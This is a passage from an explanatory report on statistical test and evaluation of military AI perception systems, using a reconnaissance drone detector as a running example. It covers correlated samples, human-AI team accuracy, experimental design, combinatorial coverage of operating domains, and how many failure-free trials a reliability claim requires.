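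A detector's success can also change its mission profile, because the opponent reacts to it. Zhao and colleagues list profiles that change over time as an unsolved problem even for self-driving cars, where the changes have non-hostile causes such as new roads and roadworks.

In war, a precise but outdated profile can give a commander false confidence, so Wiesbrock's argument that any approximation of the real population is statistically better than none is too generous. It is more cautious to calculate the score over a range of plausible profiles. If dusk accounts for 20% of encounters and night rain for anything from 20% to 60%, the detector's weighted score falls from 86% to 72% as the share of night rain rises. It meets an 80% requirement only if night rain makes up less than about 37% of encounters. Intelligence officers may be unable to predict the exact share, but they can probably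 judge whether it is likely to exceed 37%.

The profile should be settled before the test, so that nobody can choose a favourable one after seeing the results. It may need revision later. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators as ideas about the mission develop. Those revisions should apply to the next test.

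### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

Every margin of error above assumed independent trials, which consecutive frames of one truck are not. Survey statisticians met the same difficulty when they interviewed several people in each household or tested whole classes of pupils. Their correction uses the correlation ρ between two results from the same group. For the detector, ρ is 0 if a hit in one frame carries no information about other frames from that flight, and 1 if all frames from a flight are hits or all are misses. With m frames per flight, the variance of the overall detection rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

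design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 in the design effect represents each frame's own variance. The rest comes from the m − 1 other frames in the flight, which tend to give the same result. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision.

Suppose testers collect 10,000 frames from 50 flights, 200 per flight, and the correlation between frames from the same flight is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so the effective sample size is about 245. If the detector finds vehicles in 90% of frames, the margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points, whereas treating the frames as independent would give 0.6.

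Recording more frames on each flight would barely help. With 400 frames per flight, the effective size rises from 245 to 248, and no number of frames can raise it above 250, which is the number of flights divided by ρ. With 100 flights of 200 frames each, the effective size would double from 245 to 490. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 500 flights would raise it to about 2,080.

Flights of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) uses the classical correction, which replaces m with the sum of the squared flight sizes divided by the total number of frames. This is an average that gives long flights more weight. If half the flights supply 100 frames and half supply 300, it is 250 rather than the simple mean of 200, and the effective sample size falls to about 197.

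Noonan also shows that a dataset's effective size depends on what is being estimated. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median of a score, and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. The effective size depended on whether items from the same document fell on the same side of the cut-off. Testers should therefore measure the detector's correlation from hits and misses at the threshold they will use in the field, because the correlation between the model's raw scores may be quite different.

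Testers can estimate the variance from the spread of the flights' separate scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) divides p̂(1 − p̂) by that estimate to get an effective sample size, which then replaces n in an ordinary confidence interval. A further correction for having few flights lowers the effective sample size by about 5% when there are 50 flights and by half when there are five.

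Flights may not be the right groups either, because fifty flights over the same six trucks on two days have more in common than the calculation allows for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns a camera system that finds runways for landing aircraft, keeps all pictures of a runway together when dividing them into training and validation data. Pictures of one runway are so alike that dividing them at random would leak information from one set to the other.

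### From detections to mission outcomes

Even a precise, well-weighted detection score measures only one part of the mission. Suppose the drone helps a patrol intercept trucks. The model detects 90% of them, the operator confirms 70% of those detections, and the patrol reaches half of the confirmed trucks before they leave. The patrol therefore intercepts 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%, of the trucks. Raising the detection probability to 95% increases that figure by less than two percentage points. If engineers achieve it by lowering the threshold, the extra false boxes may distract the operator. If the operator then confirmed only 60% of the detected trucks, the patrol would intercept 28.5%, fewer than before the detection rate improved.

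A detection must also come early enough to be useful, so aviation researchers simulate the whole encounter. They usually measure near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be actual collisions. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.2 means that the system reduces the risk of a near mid-air collision by 80%.

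*AVOIDDS* (2023) provides a dataset and simulator for testing models that detect other aircraft in camera images. Researchers can measure a detector's precision and detection probability on a fixed set of images. They can also connect the detector to a controller that steers the aircraft, run many simulated encounters and count the near collisions. In simulation, missing a distant aircraft may do no harm if the detector finds it a few seconds later.

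Engineers can also start from an acceptable level of risk and work out how well the detector must perform. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) models the probability of detection as a straight line that falls with distance, and looks for the lines that keep collision risk acceptable. The study set each line at or below the real networks' performance and compared the modelled detectors with the real networks in 200 simulated encounters. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) uses risk to guide the design of the detector itself. Both approaches depend on realistic simulations of the controller and the encounters. They are harder to apply to the reconnaissance drone, whose "controller" includes an operator.

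CNAS cautions that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Detection scores can help explain why a mission failed, but deciding whether to field the drone requires a measure such as trucks intercepted per flight.

### How operators change the result

A person can correct the model's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. For a yes-or-no decision:

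team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

A less accurate model can produce a more accurate team if its display helps the operator more. Suppose a model is 95% accurate but its display gives the operator little help, so the operator corrects 20% of its errors and overrides 3% of its correct outputs. The team is then right about 93% of the time. A 90% model with a clearer display might let the operator correct 60% of errors and wrongly override only 1% of correct outputs, which would make the team right about 95% of the time. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison between a 95% and a 90% system, and calls measuring the trade-off an open problem.

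By the same formula, human review becomes harder to justify as models improve. If a model is 99% accurate, an operator who catches half of its errors makes the team less accurate than the model alone if they override more than about one correct output in 200. Helmer and colleagues observe that many designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively and often ignore wrong overrides altogether.

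Experiments have found that people working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone, which is a reason to check how the team performs. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an AI was right in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. People working with it were right 67% of the time, which was better than they did alone but worse than the AI. Compared with working alone, they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Accepting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants is called over-reliance, or automation bias. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams often do worse than the better partner would alone.

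Few trials have used military participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

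In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from a supposed AI or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth offered no advice. The main analysis used the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

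Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but these trial counts include trials where the AI's advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, and estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. They allowed for correlation between answers from the same person, for the same reason that testers must group frames by flight.

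Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but the true rate of unwarranted rejection could be much lower. The 516 trials are about as many as the cadets would have had with AI advice of any kind in the easier rounds, so the count appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and left nothing to change.

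Rejecting a system's output can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians responded almost the same way in both cases. What a force tells its operators about test results may therefore alter the performance of the team it is testing.

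The experiment was a short online survey of volunteers, and the cadets took it three years after the civilians. It measured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. The drone's operator is at least as likely to stop searching the picture because the model has drawn no box, which is an error of omission.

### Designing trials when crews are scarce

A detector can process thousands of recorded flights overnight, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that testers can get, at best, tens of human participants for most systems. They add that nobody can yet replace these participants with validated simulations.

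A recent US Air Force experiment illustrates the imbalance. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. Solutions to the same problem are likely to share mistakes. If the correlation between them were 0.2, 6,000 solutions split evenly across 20 problems would carry as much information as about 99 independent ones.

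A later experiment, DASH 3, involved six industry teams, one Air Force team and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best machine-generated plans were 97% viable and took under a minute. People needed about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best machine result with typical human performance, and Henley does not give the number of plans or the criteria for viability. Organisers also had to introduce weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The experiment is good evidence that machines can plan quickly, but a viable plan does not guarantee a successful mission.

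Testers can make better use of scarce crews by dividing the work. They first run the detector alone on thousands of recordings to estimate how often it succeeds in each mission condition. They then show crews a small selection of its hits, misses and false alarms, and measure how people respond to each. For a vehicle that is present:

team detection = p × h + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the model's detection probability, h is the share of its correct boxes that the crew accepts, and r is the share of missed vehicles that the crew finds unaided. In night rain, with p at 60%, h at 95% and r at 30%, the team detects 69% of vehicles.

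The formula helps testers decide where to use their crews. Suppose 20 crews each see ten vehicles that the model missed, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 results carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, so the margin of error on r is nearly 11 points. In night rain, where the model misses 40% of vehicles, this adds about four points of uncertainty to the team's score. On a clear day, when the model misses 5%, the same uncertainty about r adds only half a point, so crew time is more useful in night rain.

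Each crew should work both with and without the detector, on different but comparable flights and in random order. Comparing each crew with itself removes much of the variation due to skill. Asking for a first judgement before showing the detector's box, as in the West Point experiment, shows who changed their mind after seeing it. But it also makes people think for themselves first, which they may not do in the field, so some sessions should use the normal display.

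A good model rarely makes errors, so a crew might see only one or two in a session. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate mistakes to see whether people notice them. In its hypothetical military case, operators check an AI's analysis against other data, and anyone who fails to report obvious errors may be relying on it too much. However, a drill full of mistakes may make crews more alert than they would be on a real mission, and so underestimate the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

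The two-part calculation also assumes that crews respond to a hit or a miss in a short trial as they would during a long flight. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test during development. Full missions with a few crews can check the prediction. If the calculation predicts that crews will find 69% of the trucks in night rain and they find only 45%, even a small trial may show that the assumption has failed.

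## How are test conditions chosen when not all can be tried?

Crews, aircraft and test ranges are scarce, so testers can try only a small share of the conditions a system may face. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces among the conditions that vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of them.

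### Design of experiments

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing test conditions so that a limited number of tests gives as much information as possible. A factor is anything the testers vary, and its levels are the values they try. For the reconnaissance drone, they might choose five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, haze, rain, snow |
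| Terrain | road, field, edge of woods, village |
| Height | 50 m, 100 m, 150 m |
| Camouflage net | no, yes |

A full factorial design includes every combination, here 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288. In a 2012 course, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, taught its staff to judge a test plan by its breadth of coverage, confidence level and power.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles without nets and 80% of vehicles under nets. Testers need about 200 encounters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. With 50 of each, their chance is below 30%, so finding no significant difference would be only weak evidence that nets don't affect detection.

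Factorial designs save encounters by using each one for several comparisons. Suppose the testers study three factors with two levels each: day or night, net or no net, and dry or wet ground. If they change one factor at a time from a common baseline, they need 200 encounters at the baseline and 200 for each change, or 800 in total. If they spread 400 encounters evenly over all eight combinations, each level of each factor gets 200. This gives about the same power to detect each factor's average effect with half the encounters. The testers can also look for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Changing one factor at a time cannot reveal these because it never tests two changes together, such as a net at night.

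A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations. Four of the eight might be:

| Test | Light | Net | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | no | dry |
| 2 | day | yes | wet |
| 3 | night | no | wet |
| 4 | night | yes | dry |

Each level of each factor still appears twice, but some effects can no longer be separated. If nets are especially effective at night, test 4 will go badly, and because that test is on dry ground, dry ground will look worse than it is. Statisticians call this aliasing, and they choose the fraction so that the effects they care about are aliased only with interactions they expect to be small.

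Testers also need to predict results for the combinations they skipped. For hits and misses, they often fit a logistic regression, which models the odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ is 1 at night and 0 by day, x₂ is 1 for a vehicle under a net and 0 otherwise, and b₁₂ measures their interaction. Suppose the detector finds 95% of uncovered vehicles by day, 80% of uncovered vehicles at night and 85% of netted vehicles by day. The odds of detection are 19, 4 and about 5.7, so night divides the odds for uncovered vehicles by 4.75. If the interaction is zero, night also divides the odds for netted vehicles by 4.75, to about 1.2. The model then predicts that the detector will find 54% of netted vehicles at night. The true figure could be 20%, and no one could tell from the three results.

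### Abrupt failures, interactions and unlisted factors

These designs work best when performance changes smoothly and a few factors account for most of the change. A radar's range falls as targets get smaller, following a known physical law, so a few measurements can determine the curve. Learned components may have no such physical model behind them, as the guidebook on autonomous systems points out. A detector that works at 50 metres and at 150 metres may still fail at 100. In separate guidance on AI, the Department of Defense gives sensitivity to small input changes as one reason why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

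With 20 two-level factors, there are more than a million combinations. A regression with an intercept, every single-factor effect and every two-factor interaction has 211 coefficients, and including every three-factor interaction adds 1,140. Experimenters usually keep such models small by assuming that most interactions are negligible. But machine-learning models learn from combinations of features, so testers should expect interactions. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, observe that engineers generally don't need AI for a function that a single feature can predict.

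The hardest problem is a factor that nobody listed. Testers can fly the tests in random order so that a wind that rises during the day isn't mistaken for an effect of height, but randomising doesn't help with a condition that never occurred during the test. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "novelty" for data that appear to lie inside the operational design domain only because the domain's description lacks a relevant parameter. A picture taken from 100 metres on a clear day would count as an ordinary case for the drone even if dust covered half the lens, unless someone had listed dust as a factor.

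Engineers can also get the range of a listed factor wrong. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, the domain of a take-off function stops at Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation.

### Space-filling and sequential designs

To look for abrupt failures, testers can spread tests across the whole range of each factor. In a Latin hypercube design with 20 flights, they divide each factor's range into 20 equal slices and place exactly one flight in each slice, pairing the slices of different factors at random. If heights range from 50 to 150 metres, each slice covers five metres. Two flights will then test a detector that fails only between 95 and 105 metres within that band, whereas a design that tests only 50 and 150 metres would miss the failure.

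That guarantee holds for one factor at a time. If a failure occurs only within a particular fifth of the range of each of five factors, the failure region fills 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the space. Testers would need more than 3,000 evenly spread tests to expect one to fall in that region.

Sequential designs use early results to choose later tests. If 40 flights show that detection drops somewhere between 80 and 120 metres, testers can concentrate the next 20 on that range. For simulations, the Department of Defense recommends surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to a simulator's results. Testers can query a surrogate almost instantly, find where its predictions are poor or uncertain, and run the full simulation there. They then repeat a few of the simulated tests under realistic conditions to see whether the results agree.

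*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) makes a similar case for combining evidence from different levels of realism. According to the paper, traditional programmes depend heavily on live tests, which rarely supply enough data to characterise a learned model across its operating region.

A surrogate, like a regression, can miss an abrupt failure because it interpolates smoothly between tested points. Testers should therefore run some tests in regions where the surrogate predicts no failures.

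### Combinatorial testing

In combinatorial testing, testers only make sure that every small combination of levels occurs at least once, which is a more modest aim than estimating effects. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests that contains every combination of levels for any t factors. The four tests in the fractional design above form a covering array of strength 2 because they contain every pair of levels, but they miss some groups of three, such as a netted truck on wet ground at night.

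The drone's five factors have 101 pairs of levels, and each test contains ten of them. Weather and terrain alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Each test contains only one of these, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. An array of that size exists, so 16 of the 288 combinations are enough to cover every pair. Covering every group of three takes at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests. Adding factors increases the reduction in tests because, according to Lanus and Freeman, the array grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors when the strength and number of levels are fixed.

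The method comes from conventional software, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) extend this reasoning to machine learning. They point out that accidents often involve several conditions at once. One of their examples is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

A programming error usually causes the same failure whenever the triggering combination of conditions occurs, so one test of that combination is enough to find it. A detector, however, may miss 20% of vehicles in a given combination, so a single test has an 80% chance of showing nothing wrong. Testers need 14 independent tests of that combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, but a 16-test array includes each pair of weather and terrain exactly once.

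### Combinations missing from the training data

Testers can apply the same counting to datasets. If each picture comes with a record of its light, weather, terrain and so on, a program can list the pairs that occur. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for comparing two datasets in this way, which they call set difference combinatorial coverage:

set difference = (combinations in the test set but not in the training set) ÷ (combinations in the test set)

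If the drone's test set contains 90 of the 101 pairs and the training set lacks 18 of those 90, the set difference is 18/90, or 20%. It would be 0% if the training set contained every tested pair and 100% if it contained none of them. The list of missing pairs, which might include snow in villages, is probably more useful to testers than the percentage.

In an experiment with aerial images from California, a model trained to recognise aircraft in the south of the state did worse in the north, but a model trained in the north did not do worse in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the southern images lacked 12% of the combinations found in the northern images, while the northern images lacked only 2% of those found in the southern images. These set differences fit the theory, although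 two regions cannot rule out other explanations.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) reported a more detailed experiment in a paper also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and the image's position on a map of 25 regions built with a second network. Each image therefore had six pairs of factor values, and they counted it as covered if all six pairs occurred in the training data.

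| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a missing pair, so missing pairs were a good guide to where it would make errors. Coverage was a poor guide to its accuracy on the other images. At 45°, the network misclassified about half of the images whose pairs were all familiar. The set difference for the whole dataset was 7% at both 15° and 75°, but overall accuracy was 95% at 15° and 20% at 75°. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose as accuracy fell. But that relationship disappeared when the experimenters left the map, the only factor that depended on rotation, off the list of factors, because coverage can only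 reflect the factors on that list.

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal to critics who had argued that most combinations in such spaces are unnatural and that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Comparing two real datasets avoids counting unnatural combinations. However, the critics were mainly concerned with coverage of a network's neurons, so an experiment on input factors only partly answers them.

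Missing combinations can also guide which new training data to collect, with mixed results. Lanus and Freeman report that retraining a model with a few images chosen to fill gaps gave higher accuracy than retraining it with the same number chosen at random. In the digit experiment, further training only on images from the gaps brought no improvement, and mixing them into a random sample made learning less efficient. Choosing images from the regions around the gaps worked better.

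Testers can find out which factors belong in the list by training a model without a certain combination of them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing its performance on test images with and without that combination. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this with satellite pictures of aircraft and analysed the results with logistic regression. Image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision and detection probability, while the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. Season affected only detection probability, with a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur in about 4% of experiments if season had no effect. They made ten such comparisons for the two measures, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance. The method is also expensive, because it requires a new model for each combination withheld.

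### Covering an operational design domain

EASA's guidance calls for test data that cover the whole operational design domain but does not specify how to show it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure in five steps:

1. Engineers group parameters that describe similar conditions. The type and intensity of precipitation, for instance, might become one parameter, if checks show that the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety.
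2. They work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies follow from physical laws, and engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. They remove combinations that are impossible or cannot affect safety. They may also remove very unlikely ones if the certification authority agrees.
4. They divide each parameter's range into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
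5. They count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test. Coverage is complete only if every remaining combination does. Otherwise, a program lists the gaps, and the engineers run new tests to fill them.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the height difference between the aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins), and the previous advice (9 bins). Together these give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which reduced those two variables to one bin each and left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

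Many more combinations can be ruled out on physical grounds. The system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near collision requires a vertical gap of at most 100 feet. For a near collision to be possible, the gap must therefore be below about 633 feet ten seconds before the closest approach. The researchers excluded larger gaps and encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

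They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The scenarios had not been designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset may still cover few combinations.

Stefani and colleagues say the reduction from 192,000 preserves every safety-relevant combination. That claim depends on the earlier cut from 55 million, which removed most of the combinations. Real aircraft climb and descend, and the system's advice depends partly on what it advised before. A combination may count as covered after a test with only one of the nine possible previous advisories. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a wrong instruction could turn them back towards each other.

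The width of the bins also matters, because wide bins can leave a failure undetected between two tests, while narrow ones require many more tests. The procedure does not yet handle categories without a natural order, such as the drone's four types of terrain. Complete coverage would show only that the system had been tried in every bin, and Stefani and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for safety.

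### Inferring the domain from recorded data

The five-step procedure starts from a domain that experts have already described. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) builds this description by hand from a structured list of attributes and notes that a domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead infer the domain from operational records.

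Their program places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded condition. The bump's height is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the program combines the heights a₁, a₂ and so on from all the bumps into one affinity:

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a point, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The program uses held-back records to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar records. If engineers supply examples of conditions outside the domain, the program shrinks nearby bumps until the affinity at those conditions is low enough.

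The researchers tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, whose true domains they knew. They set the threshold to exclude 10% of valid records. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, whereas accepting every condition would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. However, the method accepted only 59% of the valid vertical conditions and 46% of the valid horizontal ones, because the recorded flights had never entered large parts of the domain.

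A simpler alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, so it includes any gap in the middle. With a region removed from the vertical data, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from that region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. Adding examples from the region as exclusions reduced the kernel method's rate to 0.55%.

A domain inferred in this way describes the conditions in which a system has operated, which may differ from those in which it operates safely. Fog would be inside the domain if the drone often flew in it, even if it missed most of the trucks. If the drone flew only in summer, snow would be outside the domain, even if the detector would work well in it. Christensen and colleagues therefore propose the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

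### Coverage and failure rates

The main objection to coverage is that it ignores how often conditions occur. Suppose testers try each of the 288 combinations once and the drone fails in 29, or about 10%. If it always fails in those 29 and never in the others, its failure rate in use could be 1% or 40%, depending on how often those combinations occur in the mission. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that giving every bin equal weight can direct effort towards improbable conditions, and contrast their approach with methods that sample from the mission profile.

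A combination counts as present whether it occurs once or 10,000 times, but how often it occurs in the training data also matters. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower a model's performance and that adding data did not always correct the effect.

Coverage testing and weighted sampling serve different purposes. Sampling from the mission profile estimates how often the system will fail, but it can easily miss a rare weakness. If a combination of conditions occurs once in 1,000 encounters, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. Coverage testing includes it by design. This matters in war because an opponent could deliberately make that combination occur much more often.

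Testers can convert coverage results into a mission-weighted score if they have enough trials in each condition and know how often each condition occurs. A 16-test array leaves 272 of the drone's combinations untested, so testers would need to estimate those results with a regression model and rely on its assumptions about interactions.

Keeping two separate sets of tests is safer. Suppose the drone fails in 25 of 500 encounters drawn from the mission profile, and in 40 of 100 encounters chosen to fill gaps in coverage. The first set gives an estimated failure rate of 5% for the mission, and the 40 failures in the second give engineers a list of weaknesses to investigate. Pooling the results would give a rate of 10.8%, which does not apply to any mission the drone will fly.

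## How many tests does a claim about safety require?

A detector that chooses emergency landing spots has to be far more reliable than one that only draws boxes for an operator. Its failure rate must be so low that a feasible test will usually contain no failures. Testers therefore need to know how much such a result proves.

### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the landing function chooses an occupied spot in an emergency. If the trials are independent and come from the mission profile, the function gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers pick a small probability α, usually 5%, and run enough trials that a system with failure probability p would have only that chance of a clean record:

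(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 100, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is lower. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the required number of trials is roughly 3 ÷ p for small p.

A system that only just meets the requirement will seldom pass. If its true failure probability is 1 in 200, half the 1 in 100 allowed, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure probability of about 1 in 2,800.

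For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing that the rate is below λ therefore takes t = −ln(α) ÷ λ failure-free hours, or about 3 ÷ λ when α = 0.05. The FAA's target for major failure conditions is a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A fleet of 100 drones flying continuously could accumulate that many in about four months. The target for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would take about 3 billion hours.

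One failure does not end the test, but it makes the test longer. Testers must now ask how often a system with failure probability p would produce either no failures or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = α

| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 per trial | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| Below 1 in 1,000 per trial | 2,995 trials | 4,742 trials | 6,294 trials |
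| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 474,000 hours | 630,000 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. This gives a system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100 a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

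### The infeasibility argument of 1993

Two papers in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers who ran one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

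Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely receives inputs in service. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run it on a new input every tenth of a second, it would need only 1.32 years of testing. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would save no time. Testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program.

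Another approach is to extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

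Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

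They also worked out what a clean record should mean to an observer who starts with no opinion of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of a thousand more is therefore 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of a billion more, unless they started with strong reasons to trust the system.

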